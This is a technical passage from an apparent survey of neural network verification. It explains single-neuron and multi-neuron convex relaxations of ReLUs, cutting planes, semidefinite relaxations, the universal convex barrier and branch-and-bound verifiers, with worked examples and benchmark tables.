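The triangle relates a ReLU's output to the affine sum it receives, but not to the separate terms of that sum. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) keep those terms by using the smallest convex set that contains every pair (x, y) with y = max(0, w·x + b) and each input in its own range. They still treat each ReLU separately from the others in its layer.

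The example network shows why this is tighter. Over the range [−2, 2], x3 = 1 is a weighted average of 2 and −2, with weights 0.75 and 0.25. The same average of the ReLU's outputs, 2 and 0, is 1.5, so every convex set that contains the ReLU's graph must allow x5 = 1.5 at x3 = 1. But the input (1, 0) lies on the x1 = 1 edge of the input square, so it can only be an average of points on that edge. Since x1 + x2 is never negative there, the ReLU is linear along the edge, and the convex set over x1, x2 and x5 allows only x5 = 1 at this input.

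The lower bounds, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ w·x + b, stay the same, but there are now many upper bounds. For each input xᵢ, let pᵢ be the end of its range where wᵢxᵢ is smallest, and qᵢ the other end. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the affine sum when the inputs in I are at pᵢ and all others are at qᵢ. There is one upper bound for every set I and additional input h with ℓ(I) ≥ 0 and ℓ(I ∪ {h}) < 0:

y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ) + ℓ(I)·(x_h − p_h)/(q_h − p_h), with the sum over all i in I

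For x5 = max(0, x1 + x2), both inputs have p = −1 and q = 1. The sum ℓ is 0 with one input at −1 and −2 with both, so there are two upper bounds:

- x5 ≤ x1 + 1
- x5 ≤ x2 + 1

Averaging x5 ≤ x1 + 1 and x5 ≤ x2 + 1 gives x5 ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1, the upper side of the triangle. For x6 = max(0, x1 − x2), the bounds are x6 ≤ x1 + 1 and x6 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding x5 ≤ x2 + 1 and x6 ≤ 1 − x2 shows that x7 = x5 + x6 is at most 2, its exact maximum, although neither inequality contains both x5 and x6. In the second layer, the same formula gives x10 ≤ 2 − x6, so x11 = x5 + x6 + x10 + 1 is at most x5 + 3. Since x5 ≤ 2, x11 is at most 5, which is also exact.

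### Finding the useful inequalities

A ReLU with d nonzero weights has at least d of these upper bounds and can have as many as ⌈d/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈d/2⌉ inputs out of d. The maximum is 2 for the neurons of the example network, about 1.8 million for 20 inputs, and 5 × 10³⁰ for 100 inputs. No analyser can include them all in a linear program for a dense layer.

It doesn't have to, because it can quickly find the one that a given point violates most:

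1. Compute how far each input is from pᵢ towards qᵢ, as a fraction of its range.
2. Sort the inputs by this fraction, smallest first.
3. Add them to I in that order as long as ℓ(I) stays at or above 0.
4. Use the first input that would make ℓ(I) negative as h.

At the point x1 = 1, x2 = 0, the fractions for x5 are 1 and 0.5. The analyser puts x2 into I and uses x1 as h. This gives the bound x5 ≤ x2 + 1, which equals 1 at this point and so excludes 1.5. Sorting n inputs takes time proportional to n log n, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues reduce this to time proportional to n.

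Two verifiers use this search. OptC2V solves the linear program over the triangles, then runs three rounds of adding the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron and solving again. FastC2V finds the worst input with back-substitution instead of a linear programming solver. It then moves forward through the network to assign each neuron a value, replaces the upper bounds that these values violate, and runs back-substitution again.

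The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified. The last column gives the number of correctly classified images on which an attack failed, so no sound verifier could verify more than that.

| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Linear program | OptC2V | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 100 | 182 | 269 | 223 | 384 | 820 |
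| MNIST, 6 layers of 200 | 292 | 477 | 344 | 601 | 901 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 162 | 274 | 242 | 436 | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, DiffAI | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, PGD | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 482 |

OptC2V verified more images than the linear program on every network, and about twice as many on the smallest one. FastC2V verified more than the linear program on every network except the DiffAI one, in far less time. On the network with nine layers of 200 neurons, DeepPoly took less than 6 seconds per image, FastC2V 57 seconds, the linear program 47 minutes and OptC2V 58 minutes.

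The barrier therefore applies to relaxations that use only a ReLU's own input range, not to every method that treats ReLUs separately. But OptC2V still left a large gap on the same nine-layer network, with neither a proof nor a successful attack for 383 images. One reason is that the new relaxation is the tightest possible only if the inputs to the affine sum range over a box. This is true in the first layer of these networks, but in later layers the inputs are ReLU outputs that depend on one another.

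### Functions with exact bounds

A different network that computes the same function can have tighter bounds. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), Baader, Müller and colleagues study which piecewise linear functions can be represented by a ReLU network whose computed bounds are exact for every input box.

For increasing or decreasing functions of one variable, even interval analysis is enough. A step that rises from 0 to β between the points s and t is

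β − ReLU(β − β/(t − s) · ReLU(x − s))

The inner ReLU cuts off everything below 0 and the outer one cuts off everything above β, so interval analysis finds the exact range. Adding such steps gives any increasing function, and the ranges stay exact because each step is smallest at the left end of the input interval and largest at the right end.

Interval analysis fails for some convex functions, such as |x|, but the triangle relaxation does not. One can write a convex piecewise linear function of one variable as a straight line plus a positive multiple of a ReLU for each bend. On an interval, the triangle's upper side is the line joining the ends of the ReLU's graph. Adding these lines gives the line joining the ends of the whole function's graph, which is the tightest upper bound for a convex function. The lower bounds add up to the function itself.

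Each of these ReLUs can open to the left or to the right, so a function with ten bends has 1,024 such networks, and the triangle relaxation is exact on all of them. A version of DeepPoly that always uses the lower bound y ≥ 0 is also exact for every convex function of one variable, but on only one network of a similar form for each function. Baader and colleagues do not settle whether the triangle relaxation can be exact for every piecewise linear function of one variable.

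With two variables, the triangle relaxation fails on a very simple function. The maximum of x and y is y + ReLU(x − y). For x and y in [0, 1], the triangle gives

max(x, y) ≤ y + 0.5(x − y) + 0.5 = 0.5x + 0.5y + 0.5

which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no other finite ReLU network for this function avoids the problem. Any such network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear. Somewhere on the line x = y there is a small square in which every ReLU either doesn't switch phase or switches exactly on that line. Inside the square, they can merge all the layers into y + ReLU(x − y) without making the triangle analysis any looser. The merged network has the error just shown, scaled to the size of the square, so the original network has at least that error too.

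The result is surprising because the function is easy to bound directly. It never decreases when x or y increases, so its largest value on any box is at the upper right corner. But the theorem only rules out exact bounds. In the proof, the bound is off by half the side of the square, and in a network with many small regions, every such square may be very small. The interval universal approximation theorem also applies, so a network that closely approximates the maximum can have nearly exact bounds even with interval analysis.

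The theorem also doesn't apply to the relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, which Baader and colleagues count as a multi-neuron relaxation because it considers several inputs together. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that enclosing the single ReLU together with all inputs to its layer adds the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which makes the upper bound on y + ReLU(x − y) exactly 1.

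### Networks trained for verification

Salman and colleagues point out that the barrier matters less if developers can train networks on which the relaxation is accurate. They trained some such networks by minimising an upper bound on the loss, computed with a dual method. For pixel changes of up to 0.1, the linear program gave a robust error of 17.2% for one of them, compared with 61.6% for a network of the same size trained against attacks. The first network's error on unchanged images was only 0.8 percentage points higher than the second's.

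For changes of up to 0.3, the linear program was within 0.4 percentage points of the exact answer, but the network misclassified 39% of unchanged images. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found a similar difference between networks. The linear program verified 89% of the images that survived attack on the network trained with DiffAI, but only 24% on the smallest network with ordinary training.

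## Constraints that relate several neurons

At the input (1, 0) of the example network, the separate triangles allow x5 and x6 to both reach 1.5, although the true value of each is 1. A multi-neuron relaxation can rule this out because it encloses several activations of a layer jointly. The polyhedra domain does this for a whole layer, which is infeasible when the layer is wide, so practical methods relate only a few neurons at a time.

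### Enclosing two ReLUs together

A joint relaxation of two ReLUs is tighter than two separate ones only if the analyser has constraints relating their inputs. If it has only the bounds that x3 and x4 each lie in [−2, 2], it must include the case x3 = x4 = 2, where both ReLUs output 2. Over a box of inputs, the two triangle relaxations applied separately already give the smallest convex set around both ReLUs.

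The analyser therefore also bounds x3 + x4 and x3 − x4 by back-substitution. These bounds confine (x3, x4) to the diamond found earlier, which the analyser then splits by the signs of x3 and x4.

| Signs | Outputs (x5, x6) | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| x3 ≥ 0, x4 ≥ 0 | (x3, x4) | triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) |
| x3 ≥ 0, x4 ≤ 0 | (x3, 0) | segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) |
| x3 ≤ 0, x4 ≥ 0 | (0, x4) | segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) |
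| x3 ≤ 0, x4 ≤ 0 | (0, 0) | one point |

The missing inequality x5 + x6 ≤ 2 holds in all four cases, so it also holds on their convex hull. If the analyser keeps x3 and x4 in the hull, it gets the stronger inequality

x5 + x6 ≤ 0.5(x3 + x4) + 1

Both sides are equal at the four corners of the diamond. Since x5 + x6 is a convex function of x3 and x4, it cannot exceed the right-hand side anywhere else in the diamond. Adding the upper sides of the two separate triangles gives the same expression with a constant of 2 instead of 1. The upper bound on x7 therefore falls from x1 + 2 to x1 + 1, and the largest value of that bound falls from 3 to 2, which is exact. The upper bound on x11 falls from 5.5 to 5, which is also exact.

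### The number of groups and cases

A group of k unstable neurons has up to 2ᵏ combinations of phases, and the analyser needs the convex hull of all of them. The number of possible groups also grows very quickly. The table assumes a layer with 1,000 unstable neurons.

| Group size | Possible groups | Cases per group | Groups if none overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 4 | 500 |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 8 | 333 |
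| 5 | 8.3 × 10¹² | 32 | 200 |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 1,024 | 100 |

All the pairs have about 2 million cases in total, and all the triples have about 1.3 billion. Disjoint pairs have only 2,000 cases, but they cover 0.1% of the pairs.

Constraints on larger groups tighten the bound less than the extra computation would suggest. In the earlier example of 1,000 neurons with random weights, constraints on pairs gave an upper bound of about 500,000 on the neurons' total, far above the true maximum of about 25,000. Constraints on disjoint groups of ten would lower the bound only to about 246,000, and each group would have 256 times as many cases as a pair.

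### kPoly and PRIMA

Singh and colleagues introduced joint relaxation of ReLUs in 2019 under the name k-ReLU. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes it as a compromise between relaxing each neuron alone and relaxing the whole layer. The analyser partitions a layer into disjoint groups of k neurons, intersects each group's input region with every combination of phases, and takes the convex hull of the resulting polytopes.

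kPoly combines this scheme with DeepPoly's bounds. It describes the inputs of each group by bounding their sums with weights of −1, 0 and 1, which gives 8 constraints for a pair and 26 for a triple. For a pair, this shape is an octagon. PRIMA, a successor from 2022, allows groups to overlap and computes approximate hulls that contain the exact ones. The time saved lets the analyser treat more groups.

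Grouping only unstable neurons can miss a useful relation to a stable one. The network y + ReLU(x − y), which computes the maximum of two numbers, has only one unstable neuron. Mao and colleagues point out that k-ReLU therefore gives the same loose bound as the triangle relaxation for every k.

### Joint constraints for two or three chosen neurons

In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) generate joint constraints for only two or three neurons of one layer at a time. They choose the neurons with a modified branching heuristic. Branching heuristics identify neurons that lose a lot of precision when relaxed separately, and these neurons are also good candidates for a joint constraint.

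The method starts from DeepPoly's bounds and takes the following steps:

1. For each unstable neuron, compute linear bounds on the network's output that hold in each of the neuron's phases. Average the bounds over the phases and use the width of the resulting range as the neuron's score.
2. Choose the layer with the highest total score, and the two or three neurons in it with the highest scores.
3. Write down inequalities on weighted sums of the chosen neurons' relaxation errors, with weights of −1, 0 or 1 and at least two nonzero weights.
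4. Find a constant for each inequality by adjusting multipliers on the known constraints. Repeat this for every combination of phases, using the exact linear function for each phase, and keep the loosest of these constants.
5. Add the inequalities to a linear program, tighten the ranges of the neurons, and start again, for at most ten rounds.

Every setting of the multipliers in step 4 gives a valid constant, as in PyRAT's constrained zonotopes. Step 3 allows 4 choices of weights for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, so Shmuel and Katz stop at three.

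Their worked example shows where the precision comes from. Three absolute-value neurons a, b and c lie in [0, 2], [0, 5] and [0, 1]. Two ReLUs take the inputs p = a + b − c and q = 2 − a + b − 5c, and the output is 26.1 − ReLU(p) − 3·ReLU(q). The property to prove is that the output is never negative. DeepPoly puts p in [−1, 7] and q in [−5, 7], so the upper sides of the triangles are

- ReLU(p) − (7/8)·p ≤ 0.875
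- ReLU(q) − (7/12)·q ≤ 2.917

These give a lower bound of −0.15 on the output, and the proof fails. Adding the two inequalities gives a constant of 3.79, which would require p and q both to be 7, but p can be 7 only if a = 2, and q only if a = 0. The joint analysis lowers the constant to 3.54, which raises the lower bound on the output to 0.1 and proves the property. The true minimum is 12.1, so most of the imprecision remains.

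Shmuel and Katz built the method into Marabou, a verifier that splits a problem into cases when its bounds are too loose. They ran the joint analysis once, before the first split, and used DeepPoly for all later bounds. For comparison, they ran two other versions of Marabou, one with DeepPoly alone and one with joint constraints for nearly all unstable neurons, in groups of consecutive neurons. Each query had a limit of 14,100 seconds on a machine with two processor cores. The table shows how many queries each version settled, by a proof or a counterexample. LeakyReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0.

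| MNIST network | Queries | DeepPoly alone | Chosen neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| LeakyReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| LeakyReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| LeakyReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
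| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

Some of the improvement could have come from the linear programs rather than the joint constraints. Shmuel and Katz tested this with a version that solves similar linear programs but uses only single-neuron bounds. It settled 194 queries, including just 33 on the network with eight layers of 100 neurons, so the joint constraints account for most of the gain.

The choice of neurons made no difference on the three pure LeakyReLU networks or the sigmoid network. On the other two, selecting neurons instead of picking them at random from a random layer raised the number of settled queries from 9 to 18 and from 10 to 29. This brought the total from 273 to 301. Running one round instead of ten reduced that total only to 298.

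On the network with products and softmax, relating nearly all neurons settled every query, seven more than relating only a few. Relating nearly all neurons took an average of 6,485 seconds per query, while relating a few took an average of 54 seconds on the queries it settled. More joint constraints can therefore be worthwhile on a small network if there is enough time.

These results come from networks with at most 800 hidden neurons, and the queries for four of the six networks all concern a single image. Shmuel and Katz did not compare their method with kPoly, PRIMA or α,β-CROWN.

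### Cutting planes

A **cutting plane** is a linear inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. The constraint x5 + x6 ≤ 2 is one for the example network. An analyser can use it in back-substitution without a linear-programming solver, by attaching a multiplier γ ≥ 0:

x7 ≤ x5 + x6 + γ(2 − x5 − x6)

The added term is never negative, so the bound is sound for every γ. For γ between 0 and 1, back-substitution gives x7 ≤ 3 − γ, which reaches the exact bound of 2 at γ = 1. The analyser can adjust γ with the same gradient steps that α-CROWN uses for its slopes.

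GCP-CROWN, from 2022, adds cutting planes to bound propagation in this way. Unlike kPoly's constraints, its constraints can relate neurons in different layers. It gets them from a mixed-integer programming solver, which represents each unstable ReLU with a binary variable a that is 1 when the neuron is active. A successor from 2024 instead derives constraints from earlier case splits, so these constraints are available only after some splitting. If the verifier has shown that no violation exists with neurons A and B both active, then a_A + a_B ≤ 1 in any remaining violation. A ReLU's output y is at most u·a, so y_A/u_A + y_B/u_B ≤ 1, which relates the two outputs directly.

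In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) note that GCP-CROWN is slightly more accurate than α,β-CROWN on the networks they tested. They did not run it themselves because it requires CPLEX, a solver they did not have.

### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation relates neurons through their products. It starts by writing y = max(0, x) as the equivalent constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0. The last constraint is quadratic, so the relaxation introduces a matrix with one entry for each product of two variables and treats the entries as new variables, which makes all the constraints linear in the entries. For an actual input, the matrix is the product of a column vector and its transpose. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, which means that the square of any weighted sum of the variables, when computed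 from the matrix entries, must be at least 0.

On the example network, the two equations are x5² = x3·x5 and x6² = x4·x6. Adding them and rewriting the result in terms of x1, x2, x7 and x8 gives

(x7 − x1)² + (x8 − x2)² = x1² + x2²

The right-hand side is at most 2, so x7 − x1 is at most √2 and x7 is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The basic semidefinite relaxation gives exactly this bound, which lies between the bound of 3 from the separate triangles and the true maximum of 2. Multiplying two known inequalities gives further constraints on the products. For example, (x6 − x4)(1 − x2) ≥ 0 excludes every solution with x7 = 1 + √2, so adding it tightens the bound.

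A single matrix for an input layer and ten hidden layers, each with 1,000 neurons, has about 121 million entries. Current methods use a smaller matrix for each pair of consecutive layers, but each of these still has about 4 million entries at this width. Most of these methods also solve a separate problem for each wrong class, so a data set with 100 classes requires 99 problems per image.

In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) combine all wrong classes in one problem by adding a variable for each class. They also remove stable neurons from the matrices, which requires replacing some equations with looser inequalities. They compared this method with two older ones on fully connected networks trained to resist attacks, using a 64-core machine. The table shows how many correctly classified images each method certified and its average time per image.

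| Network | New method | Older, layer by layer | Older, with 10% of the product constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9×100 | 25 of 96, 5,896 s | 41 of 96, 559 s | 41 of 96, 3,699 s |
| MNIST, 9×200 | 71 of 100, 5,054 s | 56 of 100, 906 s | 56 of 100, 12,184 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 121 of 139, 2,091 s | 72,136 s for one image | 92,776 s for one image |

The new method is clearly better with 100 classes, where the older ones take 20 hours or more per image. With ten classes the results are mixed. On the smaller MNIST network, the new method certifies fewer images than the layer-by-layer method and takes about ten times as long. Adding 10% of the product constraints to the older method certified no extra images on either MNIST network. The shortest time in the table is more than nine minutes per image, so semidefinite relaxations remain far slower than bound propagation on networks of this size.

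### The universal convex barrier

Mao and colleagues prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that neither larger groups of neurons nor constraints across more layers will eventually make a relaxation exact on every network.

The most precise relaxation that handles r consecutive layers at a time computes, for each block of r layers, the convex hull of all combinations of values that the block can produce from the set found so far. Affine maps and ReLUs count as separate layers. Even with r = 1, this relaxation relates all neurons of a layer, so it is at least as precise as kPoly and PRIMA with groups of any size.

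The main theorem lets r grow with the network's depth L. For any fraction α below 1, any input polytope with more than one point, and any error T, there is a ReLU network for which the relaxation with r = αL, rounded down but at least 1, gives a lower bound at least T below the true minimum. The same holds for upper bounds. The relaxation is always exact only at α = 1, where a single hull covers the whole network. Mao and colleagues call this the **universal convex barrier**.

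The proof for r = 1 needs only one input x in [−1, 1]. The first layer computes u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x). As x increases, the point (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The convex hull of this bent path contains the straight line between its ends, and therefore the point (1, 0.5), which no input produces. The rest of the network computes

2T·|u₁ − 1| + 2T·|u₂ − 0.5|

with four ReLUs. This is 0 at (1, 0.5) but at least T everywhere on the real path. The relaxation has to allow the value 0, and T can be as large as one likes.

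Later layers cannot exclude the false point, because their constraints must be sound for every point in the set that reaches them, and (1, 0.5) is in that set. A constraint that spans both parts of the network could exclude it, but adding layers that copy their inputs unchanged moves the two parts too far apart. For α = 0.9, adding 55 copying layers to the five-layer network above brings it to 60. The relaxation then covers 54 layers at a time, too few to span both parts. For α = 0.99, the same construction takes 600 layers.

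More resources do not remove the barrier because the network is chosen after the relaxation. For any particular network, a large enough r gives exact bounds, but no fixed α below 1 is enough for all networks. The padded networks are artificial, and an analyser could delete the copying layers. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers all networks, but it does not show how large the error is on ordinary ones.

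The barrier also applies to relative error, which means a network's computed range can be any number of times as wide as its true range. Mao and colleagues extended the result on absolute error to sigmoid and tanh and checked their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. The proofs concern relaxations made of linear inequalities, so they do not directly cover semidefinite relaxations, which also carry products from one layer to the next.

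### Networks with exact joint bounds

With r = 1, the bounds are exact whenever the set of possible values after every layer is a convex polytope. The example network meets this condition because its pairs of values fill a diamond or a triangle after every layer.

Mao and colleagues also prove that any network can be rewritten to have exact bounds. If the true output range is [m, n], they pass the output y through

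m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n)

which leaves every value between m and n unchanged. The difference between the two ReLUs always lies between 0 and n − m, and a joint relaxation includes this constraint. Separate triangles do not. For m = 0, n = 1 and a computed range of [−1, 2] for y, they give [−0.33, 1.33], while the joint relaxation gives [0, 1].

This construction is no use for verification, because building the extra layers requires knowing m and n. But it proves that every continuous piecewise linear function has a network for which a joint relaxation gives exact bounds. Single-neuron relaxations cannot give exact bounds for any network that computes even the maximum of two numbers. For the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1, a fairly weak joint relaxation that relates one ReLU in each layer to all inputs of that layer is enough.

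### Splitting cases instead

A verifier can also avoid joint constraints by splitting on the phases of unstable neurons and bounding each case with little computation. α,β-CROWN uses this approach, called **branch and bound**. Bound propagation on a GPU can handle many cases at once, and splitting eventually makes the bounds exact, which no fixed relaxation can do alone because of the universal barrier.

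The weakness of this approach is the number of cases. Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with time limits of 10 and 2,000 seconds per image. The table gives the percentage of images α,β-CROWN verified and the percentage on which attacks failed.

| Network | No attack found | Verified, 10 s | Verified, 2,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 90% | 33% | 40% |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 200 | 96% | 46% | 50% |
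| MNIST, 8 layers of 100 | 86% | 23% | 28% |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | 91% | 35% | 37% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 500 | 94% | 41% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62% | 34% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, trained for verification | 25% | 25% | 25% |

On the first six networks, allowing 200 times as much time settled only 2 to 8 percentage points more of the images. If neither side of a split can be ruled out early, each further level of splitting doubles the number of cases, so 200 times the time allows fewer than eight more levels. On the last network, α,β-CROWN verified every image that survived attack in about two seconds. Joint constraints would be unnecessary there, although the network classifies only 29% of images correctly.

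Liao and colleagues get better results by splitting on a few neurons at a time. They first run α,β-CROWN briefly. For the images still undecided, they compute the range of each neuron with a small mixed-integer program that represents a few important ReLUs exactly and the others by triangles. The solver handles the phases of the chosen neurons jointly, so the method combines splitting with relations between neurons. It left 8–15% of images undecided on the first six networks, compared with 20–58% for α,β-CROWN with the longer limit, and took 46 to 417 seconds per image on average.

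### Whether joint constraints save time

Tighter bounds should reduce the number of cases. Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for a verifier that keeps splitting until its bounds are guaranteed to be exact. With single-neuron relaxations, the verifier must split until every neuron is stable, but with the joint relaxation for r = 1, it can stop once every layer maps the remaining inputs to a convex polytope, which may happen earlier. In the worst case over all splitting orders, the joint relaxation therefore never needs more cases than single-neuron relaxations. Mao and colleagues say it needs strictly fewer, but their proof doesn't show this, and the two numbers are equal when all neurons are stable from the start.

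For the maximum of d numbers, single-neuron relaxations need 2^(d−1) cases, or 524,288 when d = 20, while the joint relaxation needs one. A practical verifier needs fewer cases than this comparison suggests, because it can stop once its bounds prove the property, even if they are not exact. Each case also takes longer with a joint relaxation, and Mao and colleagues did not measure running times.

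Shmuel and Katz measured running times with joint constraints computed once, before splitting. The partial method, which uses these constraints for only some neurons, averaged 619 seconds per query, and DeepPoly alone averaged 751. Each average covers only the queries that the method settled, so the two averages describe different sets of queries. If every unsettled query ran to its time limit, all 344 queries took about 220 hours with the partial method, about 600 with DeepPoly alone, and about 1,100 with joint constraints for nearly all neurons.

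The time saved comes from the hard queries. On most of the networks, Marabou settled several dozen easy queries faster with DeepPoly alone. Shmuel and Katz did not repeat the joint analysis in each case after a split because it would have taken too long. Mao and colleagues report that MN-BaB, an earlier verifier that combines multi-neuron constraints with branch and bound, worked best overall when it applied those constraints before splitting.
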